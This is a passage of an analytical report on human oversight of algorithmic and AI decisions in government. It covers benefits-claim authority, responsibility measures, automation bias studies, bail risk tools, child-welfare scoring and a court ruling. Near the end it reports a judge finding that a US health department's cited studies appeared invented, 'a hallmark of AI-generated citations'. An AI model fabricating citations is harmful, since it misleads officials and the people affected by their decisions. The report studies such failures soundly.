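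E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

With α = 0.9, the supervisor gets 0.848B if she looks into one file in five and 0.81B if she looks into none, a gain of less than 4% of B. With α = 0.5 the figures are 0.56B and 0.45B, so reading is much more worthwhile for her when the subordinate's aims differ from hers. Overload and urgency both make her less informed. An agency that buys a model to process more claims with the same staff should therefore expect its supervisors' real authority to shrink, even if the rules on who signs stay the same.

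In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior who seldom interferes benefits because the subordinate puts more effort into finding good proposals. Leaving a predictive model alone has no such effect on the model, but it affects how much effort staff make. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which applies the distinction to AI at work, draws on research showing that an employer may hold back from delegating to a more accurate AI because employees would then invest less in their own judgement. With a model, α depends on what the developers trained it to predict, rather than on a subordinate's career or convenience. A fraud model that counts honest mistakes as fraud serves the agency's aims badly, and a supervisor who has stopped opening files cannot notice this.

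### Seven powers over one batch of claims

Formal authority can be divided into parts. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims. A model flags 200 of them for refusal, and officials review only those. They clear 20, which the agency then pays, and refuse 180. Software pays the other 800 without anyone looking at them.

| Power | What its holder can do | Who holds it here |
|---|---|---|
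| Select cases | Settle which claims a person will look at | The model, at a threshold that managers chose |
| Propose | Put forward an outcome | The model, by flagging a claim for refusal |
| Set the default | Settle what happens if nobody acts | Managers, who had the software pay every unflagged claim |
| Approve | Give the consent that an outcome needs to take effect | Officials, for refusals only |
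| Veto | Stop an outcome that would otherwise take effect | Nobody, since payments go out unseen |
| Carry out | Pay the money or send the refusal | Software |
| Revise | Change the outcome afterwards | A review team, if the claimant objects |

Officials fully hold only one of the seven powers, and only for a fifth of the claims. The power to revise is a weaker safeguard than it looks. It mostly corrects mistakes made against claimants, because people whom the agency has paid by mistake rarely object.

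*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) has a similar list for research teams that include AI, which adds the powers to redirect work, reassign it and escalate it to somebody else. An office needs the power to escalate too, since an official who can only clear or refuse a claim has nowhere to send one that puzzles her. Zheng and colleagues also note that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Agenda control is this power to choose which cases or options a decision-maker sees.

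The design of an AI system often gives the model agenda control over cases. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes a typical approach in which people review the cases where the model's confidence is low. This saves time, and it works if the model's confidence is low whenever it is wrong. If the model is wrong about a group of claimants but its confidence is high, their claims won't reach the people who might have noticed the error.

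Control over the options is less visible. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) locates authority well before the final decision, at the point where designers turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. For example, an official who opens a flagged claim already sees it as a possible refusal. She might otherwise have seen a person who needed a phone call about an incomplete form, but the system doesn't offer that option.

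Agencies can change the default without changing the technology. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management, sorted systems by their place in the chain of decisions. In healthcare the systems were assistants, and overriding them was a normal part of the job. In finance they were arbiters, which settled the outcome and left the worker to explain it to the customer. In management they were "managers", because the organisation expected staff to follow the recommendation and to justify any departure from it. An agency can turn an assistant into a "manager" by adding a compulsory text box for the "reason for departing from the recommendation".

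### Delegation, advice and joint decision

The powers combine into three basic arrangements. In advice, the system proposes an outcome, and an official can choose any lawful outcome without needing the system's support. In delegation, the agency lets the system decide a class of cases within set limits and keeps the right to take the task back. In a joint decision, neither side can produce the outcome alone.

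The agency in the example has delegated the 800 payments to software. Refusals are a joint decision, because the agency can refuse a claim only if the model flags it and an official approves the refusal. An official who believes that one of the 800 claims is fraudulent cannot refuse it, since it never reaches her. The agency would probably describe its system as decision support, but only the official's choice to clear or confirm a flag resembles taking advice.

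Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe ideal delegation as a case where the person who delegates sets the goals, has good reason to expect that the system merely carries out her will, and is fully aware of how its output affects her own beliefs. They doubt that this happens often. In one example, a personnel officer uses software to rate job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, her time is short, and nobody has trained her well enough to know that it doesn't suit this one. She can truthfully say why she relied on the rating, but no reasonable applicant would accept the explanation. She has delegated a judgement without being able to tell whether the system serves her purpose, and the decision to delegate was only partly her own.

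Loi and Spielkamp also distrust the phrase "fully automated", because a human always controls the automation and is responsible for it. For example, no official decided any of the 800 payments because a manager had chosen to automate those decisions.

### Measuring influence on the 1,000 claims

The agency may want to report how much control its staff have over these outcomes. The most readily available figure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. Officials rejected 20 of the 200 flags, or 10%, but those 20 are only 2% of the 1,000 outcomes. An agency could raise its override rate by flagging more doubtful claims, without giving its officials any more power over the rest.

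A better measure is the model's counterfactual influence, the share of outcomes that would have been different without it. If officials working alone would have reached a different outcome in 300 of the 1,000 claims, that share is 30%. Officials decided only 200 claims, so at least 100 of those 300 must be among the 800 that nobody looked at, which the override rate doesn't cover.

The officials also have counterfactual influence. Without them, if every flag had led straight to a refusal, 20 outcomes (2%) would have been different. The two figures do not add up to 100% because in most claims the model and the officials would have reached the same outcome separately, so removing either makes no difference.

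Machines can gain influence without people losing it. In *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) found a similar view in interviews with people who worked on or with three systems, one of them for public crisis management. Users of the crisis management system wanted it to fetch action plans and checklists automatically, provided they could stop it, and thought this would leave them freer to make the larger decisions. Because the interviews were about what people hoped for, they show that such a gain is plausible but not how large it is.

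An agency cannot get the figure of 300 from its records, because they don't include what officials would have decided without the model. It could estimate the figure by having officials decide a random sample of 200 claims, flagged and unflagged, with the model's output removed. If their decisions differ from the actual outcomes in 60 claims, the estimate is 30%, plus or minus about six percentage points. Some of that difference would arise because officials also disagree with each other, so the agency needs a second official to read the same sample separately. If the two officials disagree on 15% of the claims, a good part of the 30% might have appeared with a different official and no model. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the model improved decisions, since the 300 changes could include 250 improvements or 250 mistakes.

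### Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, took a different route. They measure how far knowledge of what the machine did still leaves the outcome uncertain, and attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human. They define human responsibility for an outcome Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

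Y₁ to Yₘ are the pieces of information that the machine acquired, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selected. H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. With two possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. The numerator is the average uncertainty about Z that remains when all the machine's variables are known. The ratio is 0 if those variables determine the outcome and 1 if they provide no information about it.

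In the example the agency refuses 18% of claims and pays 82%. Someone who knows nothing about a particular claim faces an uncertainty of

0.18 × log₂(1/0.18) + 0.82 × log₂(1/0.82) = 0.445 + 0.235 = 0.680 bits

Now suppose she learns whether the model flagged the claim. If it did not, the agency will certainly pay, so no uncertainty is left. If it did, the agency refuses with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Only a fifth of claims are flagged, so the average uncertainty left is 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.094 bits, about 14% of the original 0.680 bits.

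The 14% figure uses the short form, H(Z | Y) / H(Z), with the flag as the only machine variable Y. Douer and Meyer use this form for systems whose classification is a plain yes or no. Their full definition also includes the machine's data and analysis, which here would include the score behind the flag. Extra information cannot increase the average uncertainty, so 14% is an upper limit. If all 20 cleared claims were among the 50 flagged claims with the lowest scores, and nothing else in the machine's data helped to predict which of the 50 they were, the figure would fall to about 7%. If officials simply cleared the 20 claims with the lowest scores, it would be zero, despite the 20 overrides, because their decisions would add no information to what the model already contained.

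| Measure | Calculation | Result | What the agency has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20 / 200 | 10% | What officials did with each flag |
| Officials' counterfactual influence | 20 / 1,000 | 2% | The same, and the total number of claims |
| System's counterfactual influence | 300 / 1,000 | 30% | How officials would have decided alone |
| Human responsibility, from the flag only | 0.094 / 0.680 | 14% | The flag and the outcome for every claim |

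Douer and Meyer designed the measure for intelligent systems and automation in general. They demonstrated it on an autonomous weapon that classifies targets and leaves its operator to decide whether to engage them. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has information that the machine lacks. Her responsibility was below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, and close to zero when it was more than three times as good. Her responsibility was between 40% and 60% when the two were equally good, and between 60% and 80% when they were equally bad.

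The person's responsibility also depended on whether she and the machine's designers weighed errors alike. With a machine three times as good as she was, her responsibility was below 10% if they did, and rose to 40–50% if they differed widely. A benefits official who considers a wrongful refusal far worse than the designers did has reason to rely less on an accurate flag, so her responsibility would be higher on Douer and Meyer's measure.

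Douer and Meyer's weapon operator had the same responsibility whether the system waited for her approval or went ahead unless she stopped it. This seems to contradict Baum and Laux, who treat that as the difference between a gate and a switch. They disagree because Douer and Meyer left out time. Both arrangements lead to the same outcomes if the operator considers every case properly. If she falls behind, refusals she hasn't read are held under the first arrangement but issued under the second.

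People behave roughly as the model predicts, at least in a laboratory. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility participants took and how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on the system too little, and their extra influence made the outcome worse. A public body that aims for a high human share should consider that it can worsen decisions in such cases.

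### What the measures miss

These figures don't show whether the officials who confirmed 180 flags studied each file and agreed with the model, or deferred to it and clicked through the list. Douer and Meyer's measure doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it counts only what the human adds to the machine. An official who checked every file carefully and always reached the model's conclusion would score zero. So would one who reversed every flag, since anyone who knew the flag could predict the outcome. An official who cleared a tenth of the flags at random would score the same 14% as the conscientious officials in the example. To detect deference, an agency has to see what officials do when the model is wrong, for instance by having them decide a claim before they see its flag.

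Douer and Meyer call their measure of influence "responsibility", but they mean causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to outcomes. They separate it from the duties of a role and from legal and moral responsibility. They worry about operators who are blamed for systems they could barely affect. That worry is fair, but a low score does not by itself excuse an official. Her score may be low because the design gave her two minutes and no evidence, or because she chose not to read the evidence she had. Legal responsibility for the decision is a separate question, covered in a later section.

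A rival measure gives the official a different result. It assigns each participant a responsibility of 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would make that participant's choice decisive. If five members of a panel all vote to refuse a claim, two others would have to change sides before any one vote mattered, so each member's responsibility is 1/3. In the example, a refusal needs the official's approval, so her choice was already decisive, N is zero, and her responsibility for each refusal is 1. Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies to one outcome that is already known and cannot help to design a system. That is true, but a claimant who has lost her income is also concerned with one known outcome, and may reasonably find the official's power to stop the refusal more relevant than an average of 14%.

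An average override rate can also hide which decisions officials change. Suppose that 160 of the 200 flagged claims are routine and 40 are hard. Officials in one office might clear 2 routine claims and 18 hard ones, overruling the model on almost half the claims where judgement matters. Officials in another might clear 20 routine claims with obvious typing errors and none of the hard ones. The override rate is 10% in both offices, and the 14% figure is also the same. An agency that wants to know where its staff make a difference has to report hard cases separately and identify them by some means other than the model's own confidence.

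### Whether a machine can hold authority at all

Several recent proposals no longer use a single scale from human to machine. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday tasks that an AI agent might do for them. The paper distinguishes execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how far the AI directs the activity) and authority (who approves or overrides). People who wanted the AI to lead tended to want more automation, but those who wanted to stay involved did not want noticeably less automation. In their written answers, 48% described the AI doing the task by itself and 66% described it helping or working with them. About a quarter described both. For example, one person wanted the AI to find appointment times and then ask before booking.

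Separating who does the work from who holds authority makes sense for public bodies too. A caseworker can leave all the typing to an agent and keep every approval, or do most of the work herself under a schedule that software sets. But the evidence for this separation is weaker than the scheme makes it seem. Respondents judged imaginary situations in their own lives, most already used AI a lot, and only those open to some AI involvement received the written question. Authority emerged as a theme in those written answers, and the questionnaire had no scale to measure it.

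Zheng and colleagues reach a similar division through analysis rather than a survey. For every activity in a project, they record who performs it and who has the authority to make each consequential decision about it. One of their examples is the Virtual Lab, a research system in which a human sets the objective and an AI "principal investigator" directs discussions among other AI agents. They classify the AI's direction of these discussions as authority, alongside the human's authority.

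Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, would object to that entry. In their view, a machine's output can acquire authority through an organisation's rules without the machine holding authority as a human office-holder does. They imagine an AI that recommends how to share out work. At first, staff may question its recommendations and a manager decides. Later, the same recommendations become the default, and employees have to justify any departure from them. The people in charge have changed how they use their own authority, while the AI has stayed the same. Responsibility remains with the people and organisations that set up and run the arrangement.

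This is a convincing account of formal authority, since the model in the benefits agency has no office or duties and nobody can call it to a hearing. The account also draws attention to people whom the usual measures leave out, such as the managers who set the model's threshold. Suppose they raise it so that the model flags 150 claims instead of 200. Officials had cleared only 20 of the 200, so at least 30 of the 50 claims no longer flagged are ones that the agency would have refused and now pays. That change alters more outcomes than the officials did in all 1,000 claims.

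The objection is less persuasive for patterns that nobody chose. A model may learn to flag people who move house often without any manager having decided that they deserve suspicion. The flags then do not reflect anyone's use of authority. Managers have formal authority over the pattern because they can withdraw the model once they know about it, but nobody has real authority over the pattern until someone looks for it.

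## Human review: what officials do with AI recommendations

Researchers cannot tell from an override rate whether officials read the files they confirmed, so they look at what officials do when the system's advice is wrong or conflicts with other evidence in the file. Psychologists who studied pilots and doctors call it automation bias when people follow a system's advice despite good evidence against it. For example, a pilot may act on a false alarm, or miss a fault because no alarm went off. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore useful advice, often because they have seen the system make a mistake. Officials may also show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or their existing beliefs.

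### What the reviewer sees and what an override costs

Researchers have studied human review most closely in American bail decisions. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses a defendant's age and eight facts about past crimes and missed hearings. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. Local rules convert the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

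How much the judge knows beyond the score depends on the court. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers four Utah counties where no defendant or lawyer appears at this stage. The judge logs in to an online system to read the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and whatever criminal record she decides to look up. She therefore has little information that the formula lacks. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the defendant attends a hearing, and the prosecution and defence see the same score as the court. Either way, the decision usually takes minutes.

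Overruling a recommendation can also expose an official to blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated this effect from that of the information in a score, using a June 2011 policy change in Kentucky. Judges could already see whether a formula rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The new policy recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate, and left the formula unchanged. In cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone made judges 30–40% more likely to choose the lenient option. It also had an effect in cases where the score gave judges no new information. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors.

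Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modelled the same idea by treating a recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it. But nobody measured blame directly, and judges may have treated an official policy as an instruction. The effect may not have lasted, since an earlier study of the Kentucky reform found that an initial rise in releases almost disappeared within a few years.

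Judges get feedback only on the mistakes they make in releasing people. Better feedback seems to help. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews laboratory studies in which laypeople sometimes predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool, but in the best-known of these studies, participants learned after each guess whether it was right. People did considerably worse without this feedback, which officials seldom get.

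### Three experiments in the Netherlands

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report the best-known experiments on automation bias in government. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

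If people defer to machines in particular, more participants should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when the score comes from an algorithm. They did not.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

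The small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were reliably less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. In all three studies, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The second study also tested selective adherence. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively whether it comes from a person or a machine.

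These results give little reason to think that an algorithm causes much bias. The overall gap is only just significant, and only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction. Nearly all of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, among whom the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, they were 11.6% and 10.6%. The groups were too small to show that an algorithm reduces the bias.

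The pattern reversed among the civil servants in the third study, who dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks before. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to pick out benefit claims for closer checks. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were about as willing to follow the algorithm as to follow the consultants.

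The explanation is plausible, but the civil servants may also have been hiding their prejudices, since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. No comparable survey from before the scandal exists to settle the matter. Human review failed in the scandal itself. Tax officials checked every flagged claim by hand, but the Dutch data protection authority found that their individual investigations discriminated too.

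These experiments rule out less than their conclusion suggests. Participants made one decision, without time pressure, with the contradicting evidence printed beside the score. A caseworker with thirty drafts to approve may never reach the physiotherapist's letter that contradicts the recommendation. The experiments also measured automation bias by comparison with deference to consultants, so someone who defers blindly to any expert, human or machine, shows none. If the score really was 95% accurate, the people who ignored it may have made the worse choice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves expect deference to grow as officials get used to reliable systems, as happened with pilots.

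### Judges who overrule risk scores

Field trials avoid some of these problems because the decisions are real. In Dane County, a court employee numbered cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the court received the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases. Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. In both trials, the researchers knew what the PSA recommended even when the judge did not, so they could count how often judges who had not seen the recommendation decided differently from it.

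| Trial | Decisions against the recommendation, PSA hidden | Decisions against the recommendation, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Showing judges the PSA's recommendation led them to match it in about six more decisions out of every hundred, in both Dane County and Utah. When they disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher than the judge in Dane County, but in Utah the judges were much harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without bail in Utah, judges still required money bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 72% if they had.

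Nothing suggests that the PSA made the Dane County decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same rate of misclassification with and without it. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed hearings and violent crime, mostly because it would have required bail from people who did not need it. A large language model deciding alone would also have been less accurate, although the model was older than those now in use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the original analysis of this trial covers a single judge, who may have been unusually good.

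The final evaluation, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covered the whole trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It found that 28% of defendants were arrested for new crimes when the court had the PSA and 27% when it did not, a difference well within chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change either. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from others, and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

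That estimate alone could explain the result. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' study, the PSA changed about 53 of the 948 decisions in which the judge saw it. If bail could influence 5% of those defendants, fewer than three people would have behaved differently. An agency that evaluates a system only by its effect on reviewers' accuracy can miss this problem. Imai and colleagues make a related criticism of risk scores in general. The scores predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, so a high score does not show whether bail would prevent a crime, make no difference, or make things worse by causing the defendant to lose a job.

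Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of recommendations on sentencing declined over time. But frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions. In the large American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm and releasing the same number of people. The conflict with the Dane County findings is smaller than it seems, because the two places used different tools and Dane County's predicted badly.

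The few judges who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although they could learn almost nothing about the next case from that arrest.

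Overrides can also introduce discrimination. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so a reform meant to make bail fairer increased racial disparities. The Kentucky case shows selective adherence more clearly than the Dutch experiments do.

Judges are also unusual officials, because they have high status and legal training, and nobody expects them to agree with a formula. Polish employment counsellors had less freedom in practice. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they changed the category that a profiling system had assigned to an unemployed person in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The counsellors may have agreed with the categories, but they changed them so rarely that the system was effectively deciding. Poland has since abandoned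 the system.

### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania created a rare test of whether staff notice wrong advice. Workers on Allegheny County's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate, using scores from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. If the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen shows "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. For a time after the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low.

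De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the launch. Staff caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had good reasons for their choices.

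Staff were less successful with false alarms. They chose not to investigate 43% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked "mandatory", compared with 34% of all cases marked "mandatory". The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding more flags. Outside the highest scores, an inflated score made little difference to what staff did. They may not have noticed it, or their own information may have supported the same decision.

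The tool seemed to improve decisions overall. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Black and white families fared similarly when staff departed from the tool's advice. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no other change in policy or in the type of calls.

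The paper offers several reasons why staff caught errors. Hotline workers heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including facts that the tool had read as zero. They had also done the job for years without a score. Finally, the tool gave them only a number, without an explanation. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records.

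### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that governments had adopted human oversight without asking whether it works. Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as European data protection law does. Others, such as Canadian federal policy, require a human to make the final decision. The most demanding require "meaningful" review, as Washington State does for some uses of face recognition.

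Green thinks all three approaches fail. A ban on fully automated decisions encourages agencies to add an official who just clicks "approve". Giving that official real discretion does not help if she uses it badly. London police who reviewed face-recognition matches judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. Policies that ask for meaningful review usually require officials to understand the system and not rely on it too much. But automation bias persists after training, and in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

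His second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by making bad systems acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in sentencing. It acknowledged doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may not change anything. He adds that if a tool needs constant correction, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

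Human oversight can also let managers take credit when an algorithm works and blame caseworkers for missing its errors when it fails. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics attacked it, the service called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Green would make the institution justify the whole arrangement before using it. The agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed human review works. It would then publish this justification, and could use the system only after democratic review and approval. (He does not want to ban algorithms or remove people from decisions.)

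Green is right to criticise laws that require a person to be present but not to do anything useful. His conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Allegheny's staff corrected many wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the PSA would have done alone. Green also relies on a value judgement when he calls some overrides harmful. He objects to judges who reject a recommendation of release and jail more people, but Imai and colleagues show that whether judges do better with or without the PSA depends on how one weighs the harm of bail against the harm of crime.

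Approval in advance also can't replace a person who looks at cases. Allegheny's database fault appeared after the tool was in use, and nobody writing a justification beforehand would have predicted it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions data errors and unusual facts as reasons to let a person override a rule or algorithm. But Green's proposal and good review can support each other, because an agency that has to prove its reviewers catch mistakes will need to test those reviewers.

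### When a human and a system do better together

A reviewer improves on a system only if she corrects more mistakes than she creates. Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes and the system gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong recommendations, but also reverses a share s of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

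This is smaller than e only when

c / s > (1 − e) / e

If an AI system is wrong 10% of the time, an official reviewing its recommendations has to reverse wrong ones at more than nine times the rate at which she reverses right ones in order to fix more errors than she introduces. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, she has to reverse wrong ones at more than 49 times the rate for right ones.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI system's wrong recommendations and wrongly overturns 3% of its right ones. With a system that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, she corrects 40 mistakes and adds 27, which reduces the total to 87. With a system that gets only 20 wrong, she corrects 8 and adds about 29, which roughly doubles the total to 41. Even with the less accurate system, the agency would make fewer mistakes by letting her decide alone if she would get only 7% of cases wrong without it.

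The calculation counts all mistakes equally, which an agency may not want to do. If the second system recommends only refusals, the reviewer has granted benefits to 8 people who were entitled to them and 29 who were not. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment would still want to keep her, by a weighted margin of 32 to 29.

Experiments also show that the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to fall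 short of the better partner in decision tasks, and did better when people and AI created something, such as a text. Today's models are newer than those tested and more often better than the person, so on this evidence the conditions for useful review have become harder to meet.

A reviewer can still improve on the recommendations of a more accurate system if she has information the system lacks and knows which parts of that information matter. Allegheny's staff had the phone call and the original records, and the best bail judges paid attention to addiction and mental health. The Utah judges had little more than a paragraph from a police officer. An agency can give reviewers more information by letting them phone claimants, make disagreement easier by not requiring a supervisor's signature for every override, and tell reviewers later how their overrides turned out.

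Reviewers also have to stay alert, which is difficult when the system is nearly always right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, mainly because of gains among the more experienced recruiters. A benefits office shouldn't buy a worse model for this reason, but it could add files with known mistakes to the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure c and s.

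Language models make the reviewer's task harder in some ways. Allegheny's tool displayed a number, and workers had to go to the records for everything else. A language model can summarise the records and draft the finding, so a busy caseworker may read the summary instead of the file and miss the independent information she needs to catch a mistake. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that these models give advice on very different subjects in the same voice, which leaves users with few ways to judge advice outside their own expertise. It also discusses earlier research on automation, which found that people skip their own checks especially when they have a lot to deal with. Agencies often buy language models because their staff are already overloaded.

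De-Arteaga and colleagues doubted that workers hired after the tool arrived would be as good at catching its errors, since they would never have learned to judge a call without it. Caseworkers who start their careers by correcting a model's drafts could have the same problem. An agency can guard against this by having both new and experienced staff decide some claims from the file alone before they see a draft.

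## Giving reasons and correcting mistakes

After an official approves a refusal, the agency has to tell the claimant why. Writing the reasons down disciplines the official, who may notice that nothing in the file supports one of them. The claimant can also see from the reasons what to dispute. If the letter to the warehouse worker relies on her being able to walk 200 metres, she can reply with her physiotherapist's account of the rest of her day. A tribunal or court can then compare the stated grounds with the file and the statute.

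### A court examines an agency's reasons

On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three days later it ended nearly all the existing grants. The termination letters used stock wording, including the complaint that some curricula "normalize adolescent sexual activity". Staff in Hennepin County, Minnesota, could only guess what the department objected to. The county and three other organisations sued.

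In August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) found the new policy probably unlawful. American law requires an agency's action to be "reasonable and reasonably explained", and Judge Christopher Cooper thought the department had probably met neither requirement. The notices told grant recipients to promote "body literacy", a vague idea about understanding how a healthy body works. Cooper said the studies the notices cited on this subject appeared either not to exist or not to support the text, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

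The judge quoted a declaration from the plaintiffs' side about seven cited articles. Two seemed to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) attributes this count to the judge himself.

Cooper's remark describes how the citations look, but he did not find that anyone at the department used AI. His conclusion did not depend on such a finding, because an invented study cannot support a policy, whether a person or AI invented it. He also objected to undefined terms, the weak evidence for teaching only abstinence, and the department's failure to acknowledge that it had changed its policy. The ruling is preliminary, and he made it without the full administrative record.

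At the hearing, the government's lawyers said that not all programmes had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper disregarded this argument because a court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it decided, not better ones its lawyers think of later. If an agency has a language model write its reasons after the decision, a court could disregard them under the same rule.

### Justifications and causes

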